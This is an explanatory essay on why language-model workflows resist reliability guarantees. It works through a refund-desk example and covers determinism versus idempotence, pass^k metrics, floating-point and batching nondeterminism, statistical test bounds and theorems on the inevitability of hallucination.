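# Why language model workflows resist reliability guarantees, and what checked steps can guarantee

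## What a workflow is and what a guarantee would have to say

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies now build these models into programs that answer customers, handle insurance claims and write software, and one request can set off dozens of model calls. A workflow is a program that carries out a task through several model calls mixed with ordinary code. Workflows are hard to vouch for because the same request can produce different outputs, a step that runs twice can pay a customer twice, and nothing ensures that the model will follow the instructions in its prompt. Whether anyone can guarantee what a workflow does depends partly on its engineering and partly on the meaning of "guarantee", a word people use loosely.

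### The parts of a workflow

The smallest part of a workflow is the language model call. Ordinary code sends the model a text prompt, which the model treats as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software running the model picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a token that marks the end. The added text is the output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes the call as y = LM(c), where c is the context and y the output. Unlike the mathematical function this notation suggests, a call often returns different outputs for the same context, because the software usually draws tokens at random and the underlying arithmetic can vary slightly between runs.

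In each call, a model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the text supplied for that call. If the refund policy is missing from the context, the model cannot look it up on its own.

A model that only produces text needs tool calls to take actions such as paying someone. The developer describes a set of functions in the prompt, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund", and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains such a request, ordinary code parses it, runs the function with the arguments the model wrote, and adds the result to the context of the next call. Because the request and its execution are separate, the code can reject a request before running the function.

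The code that does all this is the harness. It builds the prompts, runs the tool calls, tracks the task's state and determines what happens next. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness widely, as everything in an agent except the model ("Agent = Model + Harness"). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a system for managing context, meant to give the model everything useful at each step and nothing misleading. The wide definition works better for questions of reliability because it includes code such as a cap on refund size, which does nothing for the model's context but may be the most important line in the program. Even Pan and colleagues, who built a harness whose policy sits in plain-language documents that a model interprets, left tests, parsers and validators in code because those parts need exact and reproducible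 behaviour.

*Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses "workflow" more narrowly, only for systems in which code sets the path in advance. It uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. The wider sense of "workflow", which covers both, suits a discussion of reliability because both kinds of system call the same models and tools. A step is one unit of a workflow, with a defined input and output.

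A refund desk makes a convenient example. A customer of an online shop writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The workflow then runs four steps:

1. Extract: a model call turns the message into an order number and a reason, and code fetches the order.
2. Apply the policy: a model call receives the order and the shop's refund rules, and returns a decision and an amount.
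3. Pay: a tool call instructs the payment service to return the money.
4. Notify: a model call drafts an email to the customer, and a tool call sends it.

Extracting the order and applying the policy change nothing outside the workflow. Paying and notifying do, and such outside changes are side effects.

### Deterministic and idempotent

A step is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. It is idempotent if running it several times leaves the world in the same state as running it once. A step can have either property without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both seem to imply that repetition is harmless.

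| | Idempotent | Not idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Set the ticket's status to "closed" | Send the shop's standard refund email |
| **Not deterministic** | Have a model classify the complaint | Have a model write an email, and send it |

Setting the ticket's status to "closed" ten times returns the same answer each time and has the same effect as setting it once. Sending the standard email ten times also uses the same text and returns the same "accepted" from the mail server each time, but the customer receives ten emails. A model that classifies the complaint may return "damaged" on one run and "faulty" on the next, but this changes nothing in the outside world until a later step acts on the label. If a model writes the email and a tool sends it, repeating the process sends a second email, possibly with different contents.

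The two problems need separate remedies, because the shop could still pay twice even if the model were perfectly repeatable, and a payment service that ignores duplicates would not make the decision to pay any more stable.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, similarly defines a tool as idempotent if repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect on its environment. Developers can label a tool as idempotent, but the label is off by default and is only a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A harness that repeats a payment because of the label therefore depends on whoever wrote the label being right.

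### Average accuracy and reliability

Average accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed across a collection of tasks. Reliability, in the sense that matters to a customer, is whether the same task succeeds every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. It also compares two agents with 60% accuracy. One always succeeds on a fixed 60% of the tasks, and the other succeeds 60% of the time on every task. The first agent's failures are far easier to manage, because the operator can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

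Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate, and averaging over tasks. The value is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, and the other scores 0.2², or 0.04. An agent that fails every task would also score 1, so the measure is of little use without accuracy.

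Two other measures combine consistency with success. The first, pass@k, comes from tests of code generation and is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of simulated customer service, added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and a task succeeds with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k. The score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks. Here k is the number of attempts at a whole task, not the number of steps within it.

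Suppose two versions of the refund workflow both have an average accuracy of 90%. In version A, each request has a 90% chance of succeeding. In version B, 90% of requests always succeed and the other 10% always fail.

| | Average accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | over 99.99% | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% |
| Version B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For an average accuracy of p, pass^k can lie anywhere from p^k, when all tasks are equally difficult, up to p, when each task always succeeds or always fails. The curve of x^k bends upwards, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks has a higher pass^k than a uniform set with the same average accuracy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, about 42%. That figure is right for a single task, but for a mixed set of tasks with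 the same average, it is the lowest possible value.

Which measure matters depends on what happens to the failed attempts. If someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, version A is better. A workflow that pays out on its first attempt can't discard a bad decision and try again unless something checks the decision before payment.

Real systems fall between the extremes, and not all in the same place. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, among them order changes and refunds, with 20 attempts at each task. Code judged every attempt by the state in which it left the shop's or company's records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 came out almost level on average accuracy, at 58.3% and 57.4%. Their records over 20 attempts look very different:

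| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed in none | 147 | 31 |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |

If all tasks had been equally difficult for GPT-6 Astra, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. Its actual results were much closer to version B's, with many tasks it always solved and many it never solved. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but reliably solved far fewer. Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 by raising the observed success rate to the twentieth power, which slightly overstates the true value on average. The counts of tasks passed every time don't depend on this calculation, and they show the same gap.

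Running each task once cannot reveal any of this, because it shows only whether the task succeeded or failed that time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers still report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

### Structural guarantees, statistical guarantees and evidence

Even a very high pass^k measures only past attempts. A guarantee based on it requires more than that measurement, and some guarantees do not rest on measurement.

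A structural guarantee is a property that holds in every run because the harness enforces it, whatever the model outputs. In the refund workflow, code can look up what the customer paid for the order and reject any refund request above that amount. This guarantees that no refund exceeds the price paid, whatever message comes in, even a confused or malicious one. It does not ensure that the customer deserved the refund. The guarantee requires that every payment goes through this code, that the code has no relevant bugs, and that the recorded price is right.

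τ-bench contains rules with and without this kind of backing. If an agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the database function returns an error, and no wording from the model can change that. The airline's baggage allowances, by contrast, appear only in the written policy. The agent has to fill in the number of bags to charge for, and no code stops it from entering the wrong one. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends putting the sensitive parts of a task on the enforced side: ordinary code should run them and should check the real state of the system instead of taking the model's word for it.

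There may be no simple rule for the refund decision itself, in which case a statistical guarantee is often the best available. Such a guarantee bounds how often failures occur on inputs like those tested. Suppose the shop draws 300 past requests at random, runs the workflow on them without paying anyone, and finds no wrong decisions. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the shop would get a result this clean less than 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The shop can then state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This holds only if the 300 requests are independent draws from the same stream as future ones, the model, prompt and tools stay the same, and the shop can reliably recognise a wrong decision. At 10,000 requests a month, the bound still allows up to about a hundred wrong decisions, and it does not identify which ones.

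A successful demonstration or a good benchmark score is usually only evidence of good performance. The score may partly reflect luck in the choice of questions, a problem that Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) addresses. Li and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy a 95% interval of 54.3% to 62.3%, which accounts for the chance selection of tasks. The interval doesn't account for the difference between real customers and the simulated ones in the test, whom the researchers instructed to stay cooperative and keep to the facts supplied.

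Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (including the expected inputs) and documented evidence. Defining failure is difficult. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evaluations, an agent can report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts and found that 81% had ended cleanly after at least one tool call that changed a record, so they would have looked like successes at a casual glance. A check of the final database can also miss failures. An agent can get full marks on τ-bench even if it processed a return without first asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. For the refund desk, then, "the refund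 succeeded" has to mean something like "the right customer received the right amount once, under the policy, and after any required confirmation."

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition transfers directly to AI agents, because failure is ambiguous, the range of possible requests is open-ended and the surroundings keep changing. They prefer to measure behaviour now and formalise later. Pan, Hong and Xie think the established methods still provide a usable foundation, provided that engineers retest whatever a change to the model, prompt or tools affects. Rabanser and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to a general assistant that may meet any website or instruction. It applies less to a refund desk, which has a fixed set of tools and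 a written policy, and less again to the desk's individual steps, which have narrower inputs, although customers can write whatever they like in the first message. If the shop replaces its model, the 1% bound on wrong decisions needs a new test, but the cap on refunds still holds as long as the code around it is unchanged.

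## Why the same request can produce different outputs

The refund desk is harder to test because the same request can get different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model usually picks tokens at random. Developers can often turn off the random selection, but the outputs may still differ because rounding errors in the model's arithmetic depend on what else the server is doing.

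### Random sampling

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. Suppose a model has to label a complaint and only two labels have a real chance: "damaged", with a logit of 2, and "faulty", with a logit of 1. At temperature 1 the software picks "damaged" 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At temperature zero the formula no longer works, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding, and it involves no chance.

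Random picks can also be repeatable. Software computes its "random" numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series. The sampler in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, uses a seed this way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that the same prompt and seed then give the same text, even at temperatures above zero, as long as the logits are also the same.

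Callers don't always have this much control. The AI company Cohere lets them set a seed but warns that model updates may invalidate it. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings without returning an error.

### The order of addition

With greedy decoding and a fixed model, one would expect identical outputs. They can differ because computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Take a format that keeps three digits, and add 1230, 4 and 4:

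- (1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 both times.
- 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240, because 1238 rounds to 1240.

Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give a different total, and both totals follow the rules of the format. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

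A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single number, often in bfloat16, a 16-bit format precise to two to three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in a different order changes the last binary digit of the result in bfloat16, but not in a 32-bit format.

GPUs, the chips that run most models, carry out operations such as matrix multiplication using programs called kernels. These kernels add numbers in a fixed order for an input of a given shape, but the order can change when the shape does. If a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit. Changes in the order are often attributed to GPUs working on many parts of a sum in parallel and adding whichever part finishes first, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this does not happen when a language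 model generates text.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the GPU computes each sum. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can work through whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give each part to a different core and add up the partial totals. A sum of 1,000 terms might be added in one sequence when the server is busy and in four sequences of 250 when it is quiet, with different rounding.

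Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a model's logits. The server as a whole may still be deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would give the same results, but each user controls only their own request.

Changing the batch size only sometimes has an effect. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared batches of 8, 16 and 32 on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With texts of 512 tokens, batching did not change the gap between the top two logits. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed that gap at more than half of the positions, and batches of 32 changed it at none. A team that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that its system was repeatable.

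### From a rounding error to a different text

A change in the last digit usually has no visible effect, because one token is usually far more probable than the rest. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen prompts. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The results were much the same for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and for four types of GPU. This pattern follows from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of the leading one by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025, and one of 0.99 by only about 0.001.

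Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie between two words in two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In the first run, the logit for "know" was higher by ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, which matches the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits lay in that range, moving one of them to the neighbouring number was enough to close the gap.

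Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often such flips occur. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B make 32,640 next-token predictions, first with each text processed alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times, or about once in every 526 predictions, and always at one of the 1,405 positions where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. A long answer requires thousands of predictions.

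A single changed token can change everything after it, because the model continues from the text it has already produced. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a model one at a time, then again on a server that mixed them into changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text.

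Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this chain of events with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers switched to kernels whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

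Both birthplaces are correct, so this flip did no harm. At the refund desk, the two nearly tied tokens might be "approve" and "deny". The risk is greatest for borderline claims, where the model's probabilities are closest. An otherwise harmless flip early in the model's reasoning could also lead to a different decision.

### Caches, hardware and new versions

Output can vary even on a server that handles one request at a time. An agent resends its whole conversation to the model at every step, so the server has already processed most of each prompt. To save time, servers store and reuse the intermediate results for that text, which is called prefix caching. Reuse should not affect the answer, but it changes the shapes of the calculations and so, presumably, the order in which numbers are added.

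*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of prefix caching on 80 multi-step tasks with tools, using greedy decoding and no other traffic. With caching off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and reported probabilities in all ten configurations tested. Turning caching on changed what Qwen2.5-7B did in 37.4% of the tasks.

That share rose to 82.5% for a quantized version of the model, which stores its weights (the numbers learned in training) in about four bits each instead of 16. When the researchers ran the four-bit weights through the kernels for 16-bit models, the difference from the 16-bit version was no longer detectable, so the less precise weights were not the main cause.

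A cache can also let earlier requests affect the outputs of later ones. The serving program llama.cpp stores whole past conversations by default. When the researchers repeated the same series of 80 tasks, 31 went differently with this storage on, compared with 1 with it off. Each way of processing a request became repeatable once they restored the cache to the same state before each run. The server was deterministic given its history, but a caller can't see that history or send it with the request. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, caching made some answers right and others wrong with no detectable change in average accuracy, so a benchmark score would not have revealed the problem.

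Different hardware can also change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding in bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

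A new model version is a bigger change than any of these. Its weights are different, so all of its logits may change, including those that were nowhere near a tie.

### What repeatable output costs

*Vosti* (2026) presents a system for repeatable inference (running a trained model). The paper calls inference deterministic if the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state always produce logits that are identical to the last bit.

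The kernels in the Feynman experiment are batch-invariant, so they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Ordinary software divides a sum of 1,000 terms according to the load, while a batch-invariant kernel can always use three blocks of 256 and one of 232. This is slower. In a Thinking Machines Lab test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the lab's first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after it improved one of the kernels. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

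Gond and colleagues object that in such a mode every request pays for determinism, even if only one needs it. They measured how fast a server produced text for 11 requests at once:

| Requests | Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 11 ordinary | Ordinary kernels | 931 |
| 10 ordinary, 1 deterministic | SGLang's deterministic mode | 415 |
| 10 ordinary, 1 deterministic | LLM-42 | 911 |

LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast, ordinary kernels, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size so the order of addition is always the same. Recomputing a block is much faster than generating its tokens one by one. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that position and generates the rest again. Even when every request had to be deterministic, the server regenerated at most 11% of the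 tokens.

*MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further by recomputing only the steps where the top candidates are close. It sets the threshold for "close" by testing which values make runs repeatable, and different models needed different thresholds. Because the threshold comes from tests, this assurance is weaker than LLM-42's guarantee, which follows from how the system works. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes so that ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order. It processed 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant inference in the same time.

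Higher precision makes flips rarer, even though the order of the arithmetic can still vary. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits. In their tests, 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation in accuracy on AIME, although small differences remained on larger sets of problems. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove near-ties by training the model. The share of its answers that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but its accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

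Even the modes that developers already use have gaps. *Vosti* found mismatched logits in both SGLang's deterministic mode and the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, when it varied the batch size, the way the server divided up prompts and the reuse of cached text. When a model runs across several GPUs, they have to combine their partial results, and according to vLLM's documentation, the batch-invariant mode does not yet work for some sizes of this data. All the models that vLLM's developers have validated avoid those sizes. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface can't choose the kernels and has to rely on whatever the provider offers.

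### From tokens to whole tasks

In a workflow, a different token can lead to a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the context for the next step. Rabanser and colleagues tested how much the outcomes of whole tasks vary between attempts. Their consistency measure is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

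Consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness (to faults, changed formats and reworded requests) and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results.

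Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that the consistency measure gives the highest score when a model fails a task every time, which weaker models do more often.

Using five runs per task also inflates the consistency scores. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, and its expected score is 0.2. True consistency was therefore probably even lower than reported. However, the tested models did not cause all of the variation. GAIA involves web content that can change, and in τ-bench a second model plays the customer.

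A model can be fairly consistent. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 attempts on about three quarters of the tasks.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1, which produced 1,140 traces, or records of tool calls. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so all the variation came from the models.

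Yagubyan compared the traces on a scale where 1 means identical. Tool order scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. Combinations of model and task with a stable tool order were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. The stability of the arguments had no significant relationship with correctness. For instance, looking up "alice" instead of "Alice" makes no difference if the contact list is not case-sensitive. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word, so Yagubyan recommends that automated tests check the tool calls rather than the text.

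Tool order was less stable for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", than for clear ones, and difficult or unclear tasks may cause both instability and errors. An unstable tool order would then be a warning sign of failure, but not necessarily its cause. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those steps. But most of the tasks needed just two or three calls, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

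The finding about arguments doesn't apply to every tool. At the refund desk, the payment amount is an argument. Two runs could call the same tools in the same order, with one paying $40 and the other $400, and a comparison of tool order alone would rate them as stable.

### What determinism is good for

Determinism mainly helps the people who test and repair a workflow. If the refund desk wrongly rejects the claim for order 4417, an engineer can replay the request and get the same error, then change one line of the prompt and know that any difference in the output comes from that line. An auditor can confirm that a particular model and prompt produced the decision on file. Gond and colleagues name evaluations, safety audits and regression tests (which check that an update has not broken anything) as uses that need exact repetition. Other uses, such as creative writing or taking a vote among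 several answers, benefit from variation.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that determinism depends on whether one token clearly scores highest, not on whether that token is correct. If the model misapplies the refund policy and gives "deny" the highest logit, greedy decoding on a fully deterministic server will deny the claim every time. The desk then has a perfect consistency score on this request but a pass^8 of zero. With random sampling, some attempts might have approved the claim, and the disagreement could have alerted someone to the problem. Repeatability also covers only identical input, so a customer who rewords the complaint may get a different decision.

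## Why stable outputs would still not be guaranteed correct

Suppose the refund desk ran on a server that always returned the same text for the same input. Its developers could replay any decision, but they would still need a reason to believe the decisions were right. For ordinary software, that reason comes from proof or testing. A proof requires an exact statement of what counts as correct, which the desk lacks for most of its work. Tests cover a tiny part of what customers might write, and ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of them. Several theorems also show that language models must sometimes be wrong, but these results depend heavily on their assumptions.

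### The missing specification

To prove a program correct, an engineer writes a specification, a formal statement of the output required for every input, and then shows that the program meets it. The specification is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, because the output must contain the same items in ascending order. A refund policy might promise money back for "goods that arrive damaged". To turn this into a specification, someone would have to decide whether every possible customer message describes damage, including messages about a scratch on the base of a kettle or a dented box. Only parts of the policy are easy to formalise, such as the rule that no refund may exceed the price paid.

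In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) call formally defining meaning in the real world an open problem. They instead prove their results for an artificial world in which every input has exactly one correct output.

Sometimes the text of a question and its answer isn't enough to tell whether the answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Only the user has the information needed to spot the error.

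People who write tests have the same problem. The 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues dropped from τ-bench had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, and the models' measured accuracy rose significantly without them. Mathematics is the main exception, because a theorem is an exact statement and a proof checker can verify a proof of it.

### Too many inputs to test

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible messages.

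Engineers often deal with large input spaces by generalising from a few tests. For example, a shelf that holds 50 kilograms will also hold 40. Text inputs have no such order. Changing "cracked when it arrived" to "cracked after it arrived" alters one word but should reverse the decision, while a complete rewording may leave the correct decision unchanged.

Models don't reliably tell these cases apart. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task and compared models' accuracy on the paraphrases and the originals. Many models did worse on the paraphrases, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. Most of the same models performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random. A correct decision on one wording of a complaint is therefore weak evidence that the model will decide correctly on another.

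### The rule of three

Testing can still bound how often the workflow fails on the kind of requests it receives. Suppose it handles n randomly chosen requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. For 300 clean requests, it gives the 1% bound from the earlier example. To claim at most one failure in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean requests.

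If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises to about 47,400. A workflow can also meet the claimed failure rate and still not pass the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the claim allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 requests without a failure. It would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000 to have a 90% chance.

Determinism doesn't reduce the work, because running the same request twice adds no information. The shop still needs 30,000 separately drawn requests, and someone has to judge each decision, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes per decision.

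Like the 1% bound, this result no longer applies when the model, the prompt or the tools change. A shop that edits its prompt every week would need 30,000 new runs a week to keep its claim, unless it could show that the edit did not change the decisions. The mix of requests can also change. If the shop starts selling clothes, a test based on kitchen appliances no longer represents what its customers ask for.

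Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on conditions where failures are likely, such as corrupted data, hostile wording and broken tools. This finds faults much sooner, but it doesn't replace the 30,000 runs, because the failure rate on deliberately difficult requests is not the rate on ordinary ones.

### The computability argument

Xu and colleagues argue that no language model can be free of errors, however well it is trained. If they are right, better training cannot remove the need for a bound. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns an output. They use "hallucination" for any failure to match the correct output, which is broader than the usual sense of a plausible falsehood.

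Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. It starts with a list of models that a program could generate, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with every stage of each model's training as a separate entry. A second list contains all possible inputs, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If the correct answer to s₀ is defined to differ from h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ from h₁'s output, and so on, then every model is wrong about at least one input. If the correct answer to each sᵢ is instead defined to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, then every model is wrong infinitely often. For example, h₅ fails on s₅ and on every later input.

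The proof constructs its "correct" answers to contradict the models. It shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, which is much weaker than showing that every model errs at a particular task. A rule such as "refund any order returned within 30 days" is easy to compute, and the theorem doesn't rule out a program that applies it perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the model learns only from examples of inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply to models that get further information from databases or tools, although they consider it an open question how well such aids scale.

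They nevertheless call it a direct corollary that, without external aids, nobody should use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions. The advice may be sensible, but it needs evidence about those decisions, because the theorem doesn't identify any real task on which a model will fail. Their results on computing time are more specific. For example, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n made from two characters, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n can't list them all once n is large enough.

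In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. A model that failed on every message longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, yet a shop might never receive such a message. They prove that, given some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, enough good training data and a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. They therefore attribute failures in practice to the data or the algorithm.

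This result gives little reason to trust any existing model. It assumes nothing about the structure of language, so the training data would presumably have to cover nearly every likely input.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines systems that may abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the useful question is how many correct answers a system can guarantee. A formal theory of arithmetic that includes both addition and multiplication can prove some statements, refute others and settle neither way on the rest. No program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if any answer is allowed for the rest. Such a program's "yes" answers would form a computable set separating the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians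 have proved that no such set exists.

The obstacle disappears in simpler domains. An algorithm can determine whether any statement in arithmetic with only addition is true, though Xu and colleagues note that the time required grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. A refund policy written as a finite set of formal rules would be far simpler, so the lack of such a specification is a bigger obstacle for the refund desk than the limits of computation.

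### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a statistical argument to derive an error rate for some kinds of question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to prompts and to models that can abstain.

The argument applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the post-training that makes them more helpful and truthful. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. Alan Turing's method uses the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday mentions would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the real frequencies, will state such birthdays about as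 often as they occur in real text. It can only guess the dates, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

With at least 99% probability, the error rate err satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. If sr is 20%, m is 364 and δ is zero, the lower bound is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which more novel training data led to more hallucination, as the theory predicts.

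The bound assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing else the model has learned helps predict them. It gives no minimum error rate for facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries. It also assumes error-free training text, but errors in the text would probably lead the model to make more errors.

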